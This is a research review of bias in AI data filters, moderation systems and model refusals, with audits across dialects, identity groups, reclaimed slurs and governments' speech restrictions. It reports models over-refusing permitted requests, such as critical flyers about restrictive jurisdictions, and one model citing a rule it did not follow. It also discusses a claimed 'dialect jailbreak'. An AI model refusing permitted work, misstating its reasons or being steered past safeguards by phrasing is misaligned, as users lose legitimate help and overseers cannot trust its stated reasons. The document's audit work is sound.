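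### Whose writing counts as quality

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a simple classifier to tell a set of reference texts from random web pages, so its "quality" score is the estimated probability that a document came from the reference set. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

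Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For instance, doubling the local median home value went with a rise of one percentage point. Combined, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 14 points between the average scores of two otherwise similar schools: one with 250 students in a wholly rural county, where 20% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000, and one with 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where 60% have degrees and the median home costs $800,000.

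Location explained much less of the variation in scores than topic did. The regression on schools accounted for only 14% of it, while opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The main regression on schools did not control for topic, so rural students may have scored lower partly because they wrote about different topics. The filter would still disadvantage their writing, but the remedy would then be to change the reference texts rather than teach the classifier about rural English.

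The scores also bore little relation to ordinary measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from English proficiency exams, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. They extracted people's occupations, interests and locations from these pages, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. In one test, they removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. A filter that treated occupations alike would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. A classifier that used the same kinds of reference text as GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. When they kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores,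 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.

Language filters only have to recognise English, but one of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages gave the same text in two languages, and others contained names that the software mistook for foreign words. After Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, all the language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores.

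Two of their other results suggest that filters do not simply favour the powerful. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores, and nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers also point out that some writers would rather not have their work in a training set, so removal is not always a loss.

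### Word lists and quality filters affect women differently

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentioned people with Wikidata entries. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's label for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans.

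| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma collection | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

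The first two rows support Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove more mentions of women, but Perspective's differences are negligible. The occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the filters catching sexual content as intended. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more.

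Quality filtering was also a poor substitute for safety filtering. The Reddit-based classifier kept 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### Women in DALL·E 2's training images

OpenAI found a similar problem in its own image data in 2022. Before training the image generator DALL·E 2, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. To check the effect, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that for the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered version produced almost only men.

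OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. This lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 9%, which seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have amplified the imbalance. OpenAI doesn't report how many images of each sex the two copies produced.

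To correct the imbalance, the company gave each remaining image x a weight in training:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

The two probabilities come from another classifier, which is given equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered collections and predicts which collection each came from. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a collection that is half dogs and half cats, so dogs fall to one-third of what is left. The classifier should then give a dog picture a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, because ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6. The picture's weight is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

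The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work, because a very accurate one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as "dog". OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP.

After reweighting, "woman" was only 1% rarer than in the unfiltered data and "man" was 1% more common. (OpenAI's text swaps the two words here, but its earlier figures show that this is a mistake.) The generator's pictures also became much closer to those of the copy trained on unfiltered data. Reweighting works well against imbalances that a filter creates, but it can't restore the removed pictures, and it is designed only to match the unfiltered data, which already favoured men as chief executives.

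This case comes close to fully demonstrating propagation, because OpenAI identified how the bias spread and measured an effect by changing only the data. The source of the bias is less certain. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* also mentions both possibilities. Raters could have told them apart by checking whether the removed pictures of women broke the content policy as often as the removed pictures of men.

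OpenAI's priorities probably made the problem worse. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all images that violated its policy, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those images didn't violate the policy. A stricter threshold exposes more acceptable images to any bias in the classifier.

### What developers report now

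Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about their filters since C4. In recent reports, developers usually describe filtering in general terms and don't release the code or results. One exception was Dolma, an open collection whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

Two recent company accounts don't break down removals by group or language. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reports the effects on weapons questions, science, mathematics, code and prose. Reflection AI writes that it filtered sexual and other unsuitable content and personal information from Beam's training text,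 but its description gives no removal figures.

The omission matters more for Beam because filters for sexual content removed more women in earlier studies. A weapons filter has no obvious connection with dialect or gender, though it could work less well in some languages.

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 open-weights model also had a filter for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. In the article, Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, calls companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data and attributes this to competition and copyright concerns. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes the group's own filter against biological weapons information in more detail. The filter checks each document against a list of about 6,000 specialised terms. Around 90% of documents contain fewer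 than two of these terms and are kept, and a classifier examines the rest. This should wrongly remove fewer pages than C4's rule, which removed any page containing a single listed word.

Breakdowns of filtered text by social group now come mainly from researchers outside the organisations that build the filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four training-data filters on web text in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people more often than those mentioning transgender people (5.7% and 3.5%).

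These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they can differ between groups even when a filter treats the groups identically. For example, if the word list flags 30 of 1,000 sentences about women and 30 of 1,000 about men, and the other filters flag another 20 about women and 35 about men, the list's share is 60% for women and 46% for men. The earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier used all the sentences and also found that the list removed more mentions of women, so that result is probably sound. The transgender result still needs to be checked against all the sentences.

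Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the 2026 study and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower.

### Effects on the finished model

Measuring what filtering stops a model from learning requires training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Counting removals isn't enough, because the model may learn enough from the text that remains. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for weapons knowledge, keeping the number of training examples equal. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

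Their results also show why testing the filter alone isn't enough. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help when the researchers added it to their chosen filter. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran a comparable experiment on toxicity. They trained models from scratch on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above one of three thresholds, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the strictest threshold, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 44% to 17%. But across the methods they studied, which also included filtering the model's outputs, reducing toxicity made models disproportionately worse at predicting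 text by and about marginalised groups. C4's word list had already removed some of that text from every model's training data, so the comparison can't measure the list's effect.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic after its main training. One method trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and the others steered or selected its output. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. The strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400.

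Xu and colleagues blame shortcut learning from biased toxicity data. This is plausible given the earlier findings about raters, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. The ratio of 400 also comes from an extreme setting that made the model nearly useless on AAE, and companies would be unlikely to release such a model.

None of these experiments turned the models into safety filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an earlier study in which removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity, so safety filters built on such models could under-block. Researchers could test for a disparity by training two models on C4, one with the word-list filter applied and one without, then training both as guard models on the same labels and comparing their errors on each dialect.

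## Audits of moderation filters across dialects and identity groups

Researchers outside a company can usually test only its finished filter, mostly in one of two ways. Some write matched sentences that differ in only one respect, such as the group they name, and compare the filter's responses. Any difference in the responses must come from the words that changed. But few people write sentences like "All Lutherans are great people", and such sentences contain no coded insults or surrounding conversation. Others collect text that people wrote for their own purposes and have raters, ideally members of the group concerned, judge which of it is acceptable. This text is closer to what a filter handles in practice, but texts about different groups also differ in subject and tone, and the raters often disagree.

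### Comments, film plots and template sentences

Proebsting and colleagues tested Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt on both short and long texts. About 544,000 of the texts were short, mainly comments and tweets. Another 24,000 were longer, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They included the summaries to find out whose stories an AI writing tool might block. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the episode had the television equivalent.

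The researchers tagged the texts by identity group, using nine groups, and divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for all the texts. The table gives the worst-affected group for each of the three services that return a yes-or-no flag.

| Service | Short texts | Ratio | Longer texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people | 2.33 | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
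| Claude | White people | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the longer texts overall, so a ratio of 5.05 means it wrongly flagged about 15% of those about men. For Claude the figure was about 25%.

These results may reflect more violence in films tagged as being about men, rather than a reaction to men themselves. The researchers read 50 of the longer texts that each service had wrongly flagged or scored highly, and for OpenAI and Claude about 30 of the 50 involved violence. One of the seven datasets consisted of template phrases such as "hug male" and "hug gay", and on these OpenAI's ratio was zero for men and 3.59 for LGBT people. The templates are a more direct test of which group names trigger a filter than the plot summaries, which show what stories it would block. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, which may be why most groups'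 ratios were close to zero on that dataset. A filter can learn to pass a template test and still make more mistakes for some groups than others on ordinary text.

The most consistent finding is that text about non-Christian religions was more likely to be wrongly flagged than other text. The regression results imply that the odds of a wrongful flag were 3.1 times as high with OpenAI's service, 3.8 times with Claude and 5.4 times with Llama Guard, after controlling for the other group tags, text length, dataset type and the presence of slurs. Text about Christians had slightly lower odds than other text with Claude and Llama Guard, and slightly higher odds with OpenAI's service.

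At least one of the published figures for Claude must be wrong. The paper gives Claude's overall false positive rate on short texts as 60%. With a ratio of 1.97, Claude would have wrongly flagged 118% of the acceptable texts about white people.

Perspective seemed to do best. Its worst ratio was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. But it returns scores rather than flags, so its ratios compare median scores and aren't equivalent to those in the table. Its maker, Jigsaw, also supplied over 80% of the short texts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that toxicity benchmarks usually use the same labelling scheme as Perspective's training data. A good result on them shows only that Perspective follows that scheme, which may itself be wrong.

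### The same sentence about 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested matched sentences on a much larger scale. They combined "all" or "some" with 125 groups, about 55 hostile phrases and optional calls to action to produce 958,500 hateful sentences, and also generated about 380,000 positive and neutral ones. They ran the sentences through Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

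The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's service. Fasching and Lelkes interpret this as a fundamental disagreement about what counts as hate speech. That may be partly true, but the scores aren't on a common scale. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both.

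Comparing groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave hostile sentences an average score of 0.81 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when they were about "woke people". OpenAI's published definition of hate names religion, race, gender and several other characteristics but not political opinion, so the gap is roughly what one would expect from the policy, whether or not one agrees with it.

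Across all seven systems, hostile sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82 on average, while those about education scored 0.56. The researchers conclude that the systems detect hatred of traditionally protected groups more readily. However, five of the eight names in the sexual orientation category were slurs and the education category seems to have had none, so the slurs alone could account for much of the difference.

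On positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. The study counts the high scores as false positives, but many moderators would want to block praise for the Klan. By that standard, OpenAI's low scores were false negatives.

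The systems differed just as much on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs targeting Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Which scores are more appropriate depends on who is speaking and to whom, which the sentence doesn't indicate.

### Stating an identity or sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked whether a chatbot treats people differently because they say they belong to a group or because they write in its dialect. They studied refusals by two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, without a separate filter. They gave each model about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia to complete, on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

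Only the instruction before the opening changed. It was in plain English, African American English or Singaporean English, and some of the plain English versions began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The table covers only Gemma because Qwen never refused.

| Instruction | Refusals (of 2,201) | Refusal rate | Explicit policy refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, no stated identity | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
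| African American English | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singaporean English | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| States that the user is white | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| States that the user is Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect gets past safety measures that a stated identity would trigger, but their results for African American English don't support this. The refusal rate for African American English was far below the rate for users who said they were Black, but slightly above the rate for plain English with no stated identity, which is the natural baseline. Only Singaporean English reduced refusals below that baseline. The study also used only one instruction in each dialect, so the wording of that one sentence could have produced the result.

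Stating an identity has a much larger effect, but this probably has little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or an inability to help. Nearly all the others were requests for clarification, such as for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to half a sentence. It isn't clear why a biography would make such requests roughly four to seven times as common.

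Gemma failed to complete the sentence 8 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white, although the two instructions differed by a single word. The researchers count a request for clarification as a refusal because the user has to do extra work either way. Counting this way is reasonable for measuring how well a chatbot serves people, but it doesn't show that a safety rule caused the gap. Explicit policy refusals were more common for users who said they were white, though there were too few to draw a conclusion.

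### From trained classifiers to written policies

Perspective is a traditional classifier whose standard comes from the labels in its training data. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it for free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Websites could set their own decision thresholds, but only Jigsaw could change what the scores measured.

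Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment requires it to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the labelling instructions required only one of these conditions. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. An audit of Perspective therefore describes the version running at the time.

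Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The company won't directly help users move to another service. General-purpose language models are one replacement. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply recommends a feature that uses such a model to sort posts and can be adapted to each community.

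With a language model, a platform can write its policy in ordinary language and put it in the prompt along with the post. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, works this way. The filter uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the post breaks the policy.

Raters' beliefs and dialects are the main source of bias in a trained classifier. When a model applies a written policy instead, bias can also come from the assumptions of the people who wrote the policy and from what the model learned about the words in it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

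### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to handle with a written policy because the same word can be hostile or affectionate. Some members of the targeted group use these slurs among themselves to express pride or closeness. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether filters can distinguish this use from a hostile one.

They used 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur they call the f-word, and the b-word, which targets women. The texts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 members of the targeted communities judged whether each use was reclaimed. The raters came through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and Chance, Pattichis and colleagues didn't claim that the raters represented their communities. About half the texts came from Twitter. Nearly all the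 rest came from research collections, mainly one whose contributors wrote examples to fool hate speech classifiers, so many of the texts aren't ordinary posts.

The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o and three small open ones) and Perspective. Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each agreed with the majority of raters. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all the texts, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and mostly negative for the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

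The moderation systems did no better as a group than the general-purpose models. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so calling every use reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. Disagreement among the raters who labelled the data is another possible explanation. Chance and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The filters' performance followed the same order, from best on the b-word to worst on the n-word.

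A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If k raters judge each text and their agreement is α, the reliability of their combined judgement is about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With six raters, the reliability of the labels is 0.61 for the b-word but only 0.28 for the n-word. Even an excellent filter couldn't agree closely with labels as unreliable as those for the n-word. The filters may well be worse at recognising reclaimed uses of that word, but this test can't separate their mistakes from the raters' disagreement. It does show that asking community members doesn't settle which answer is correct.

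### Different outputs, one test

Not all nine systems were built to judge whether a post is derogatory, so the researchers converted some of their outputs. They counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard called it unsafe, if WildGuard called it a harmful request, if ShieldGemma's probability of a violation was above 0.5, or if Perspective's score for attacks on identity reached 0.7. These measures don't always match the audit's question, because a post can use a slur affectionately and still contain a threat, or be derogatory without breaking a platform's rules. WildGuard was designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so its result is weak evidence of how well it does that job. Chance and Chang acknowledge this and present their study as a test of whether such systems can replace Perspective, not as a ranking.

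The results for OpenAI's service need particular caution. Chance and Chang report that it answered their prompts with labels and written explanations, but Fasching and Lelkes say it returns confidence values and yes-or-no classifications. The explanations may therefore have come from a different model. If so, they don't show whether OpenAI's filter can follow a new definition.

The raters and the systems also had different information, which could explain some of their disagreement. The raters had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group. The basic prompt for the general-purpose models didn't include this assumption, and filters such as Llama Guard received only the text.

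The published policies help to explain some of the over-blocking. Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics. An affectionate use of a slur doesn't fit that definition, so the model departs from its policy when it flags one as hate. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. A reclaimed slur can fall under both rules, and a better model wouldn't resolve that ambiguity.

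### What the added definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the general-purpose models a longer prompt. In it, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, defined derogatory use, and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. For ShieldGemma, they added to the policy a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. They left Llama Guard and WildGuard unchanged and describe them as impossible to steer. That description seems too strong for Llama Guard, which Hartmann and colleagues list among the models that can take a policy as a prompt.

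The definitions greatly changed the models' explanations. Before, the explanations mentioned features of the text, such as emojis and hashtags, and used different vocabulary for each slur. Afterwards, they repeated "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" for all three. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

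The effect on decisions was mixed. Gemma 2 corrected more mistakes than it introduced, while Llama 3 and a model trained on chatbot conversations mostly changed correct labels to incorrect ones. A plausible reason is that the definition gives a model a criterion but not the facts needed to apply it. The definition describes reclaimed use as expressing closeness among members of a group, but it doesn't identify who wrote the post or who was meant to read it. The model can still write a fluent explanation by asserting that the post does or doesn't meet the criterion. The basic prompt also put the label first and the explanation last, so the explanation could only justify a decision the model had already made.

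ShieldGemma appeared to improve most. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed uses it found with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that were correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but labelling every use as reclaimed would have scored about 0.74. The added statement lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.13, so the statement worked almost like a higher threshold, reducing over-blocking but making the filter more likely to miss real abuse.

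The experiment can't isolate the effect of the definitions on the general-purpose models either, because the longer prompt also included information about the author. Giving one set of models only the definitions and another only the author's identity would show which helped. The author's identity might matter more, but a platform often doesn't know whether an author belongs to the group, and anyone could claim to.

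### Over-blocking and under-protecting the same group

The same filter can flag too much harmless content by or about marginalised groups and also miss abuse aimed at them, which may be why the audits seem to conflict about whether filters are too strict or too lenient. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged too much LGBT content and African American English but missed implicit hatred of marginalised groups. In one study, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Shortcut learning could cause both kinds of error if the filter treats slurs and the names of groups as the main signs of abuse.

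OpenAI's moderation service produced conflicting results too. It gave very low scores to compliments containing anti-Black slurs in the matched sentences, but often gave high hate and harassment scores to reclaimed slurs in the 300 texts. It also scored many derogatory uses of the b-word near zero for hate. The compliments may have scored lower than the reclaimed slurs because they were unmistakably positive, while real reclaimed use is often rougher. The model may also have changed between the two studies, since both used OpenAI's "latest" version, a label the company can attach to a new model at any time.

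A company could try to correct these errors by changing the threshold, but using the same threshold for every group isn't necessarily fair. If a filter scores every post about group B 0.2 higher than an equivalent post about group A, a threshold of 0.5 is stricter on group B. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for group B alone would treat the two groups alike. Fasching and Lelkes make a similar point about OpenAI's and Mistral's services. Each seems to use one fixed threshold, which may only move the bias into the scores.

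They also found that general-purpose models flag posts about different groups at different scores, and they recommend consistent thresholds, which would help only if scores meant the same thing for every group. Some of their estimated thresholds are also unreliable. They put Claude's threshold for one anti-Black slur at almost zero, but Claude gave hostile sentences with that slur an average score of 1.0, so there were practically no lower scores from which to determine the threshold.

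Separate thresholds don't always solve the problem. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, a filter catches 80% of violations in both groups but wrongly blocks 5% of group A's acceptable posts and 20% of group B's. Raising group B's threshold until the filter wrongly blocks only 5% of its acceptable posts might reduce the share of its violations caught to 50%. The company can match the groups on over-blocking or on under-blocking, but not on both. To fix this, it would need a filter that better distinguishes group B's acceptable posts from its violations. NSFW-T, one of the image-generator filters that Kim and colleagues tested, had this problem with Chicano English, while its errors in African American English looked more like a shift in scores.

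Separate thresholds also require a platform to know which group a post concerns or who wrote it. The author's identity is especially relevant when a post contains a reclaimed slur, but collecting that information creates a privacy risk for the people separate thresholds are supposed to help. Chance and Chang suggest sending such posts to human reviewers, which avoids relying on a fixed threshold. The disagreement among the raters would remain, so a platform would still have to decide whose judgement prevails.

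### Tracing an effect to its source

An audit can measure a disparity and sometimes identify what triggers it. Haq and Saldías showed that changing "White" to "Black" made Gemma less likely to complete a sentence, and the template phrases showed that some filters react to the names of groups. Neither result shows whether the reaction came from raters, the training text or a company decision. Chance and Chang suggest that the filters' weakness on the n-word fits a wider pattern of AI systems that favour white people's language, but they accept that their data can't establish the cause.

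Jigsaw disclosed more than most companies. It published its own finding that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later ran a public competition to reduce such errors. But it didn't document who its raters were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't establish whether Perspective over-flags dialect because of its raters, their instructions or the texts they rated.

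Researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying its errors after the shutdown. The scores don't cover new sentences, so nobody will be able to run a new matched test on Perspective. The researchers have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling guidelines. With these and a sample of the original training texts, researchers could have new raters relabel the sample, retrain the classifier and see whether the disparity changed.

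## Tests of whether models repeat governments' speech restrictions

Governments can also influence what AI models refuse to write. Some openly order companies to restrict political content. A government may even affect models outside its control, because its newspapers end up in the training data or because developers worry about what could happen to people who criticise it. The Oversight Board, a group of experts that makes binding decisions about disputed posts on Meta's platforms, tested ten commercial models for signs of such influence in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

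### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each jurisdiction, it picked four targets: a public office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government in general.

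The Board then put seven requests about each target to each model, in English. Two asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the target had done a good job. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to write a limerick depicting or endorsing it. The Board repeated every request five times in March 2026, for a total of 14,000 queries, 476 of which failed for technical reasons.

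The queries came from Australia and went to cloud services hosted mainly in the US. The Board switched off the services' own content filters, so it tested the models themselves, not the chatbots or guard models that companies build around them.

Staff labelled 1,090 of the answers as refusals or not. Evasive answers, such as a flyer with no criticism in it, counted as refusals. The Board used these labels to build an automatic classifier for each type of request. The classifiers matched human reviewers' labels on 97% of 390 other answers.

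On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board tested this difference with a regression that accounts for variation in refusal rates between models, jurisdictions and targets. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions (confidence interval 2.8 to 27.1). The interval is wide partly because there were only ten jurisdictions. The raw percentages imply an odds ratio of only about 3.2, because averaging over models that behave very differently makes the effect look smaller.

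The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. The odds ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.80, so there was no significant difference, but a moderate one in either direction remains possible. The models refused nearly all requests involving violence, 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

The table gives the refusal rates for critical material in eight of the ten models.

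| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models and presumably trained them on similar text, so the contrast between them suggests that later training matters a lot. GPT-5.2 was about equally reluctant everywhere.

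Restrictive laws can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet the models refused an average of 23.5% of requests about it, compared with 11.1% for the other four permissive jurisdictions, as calculated from the Board's figures. The Board's table of Taiwan results seems to have some models' names swapped, but that doesn't affect these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four. Turkey enforces laws against insulting its leaders, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan that the Board asked for. The models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is, which often, but not always, coincides with restrictive laws.

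### How far the result can be trusted

The headline figures come from two prompts, and different wording could change them considerably, as it did for the moderation models in the persona experiments. The Board also picked jurisdictions from both ends of the scale, which differ in more than their laws. For example, the English-language web has many jokes about American and British leaders but probably very few about the king of Cambodia. A limerick that said nothing negative about its target counted as a refusal, so a lack of training data could sometimes look like censorship. But most refusals were short, explicit statements, so this is unlikely to account for much of the gap.

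Models also change quickly, and the Board says it isn't making conclusive findings about any particular version. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in September with newer American models and entirely different prompts. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to two prompts or to the models available in March.

Another objection is that Meta funds the Board and makes one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick. The money goes into an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the larger gaps, so the results don't obviously favour Meta. The Board had also criticised Meta before, in an opinion on the company's cross-check programme.

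### Why the models' own explanations don't settle the cause

The models gave reasons for many of their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, and in one refusal it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, so it can't have been following that rule.

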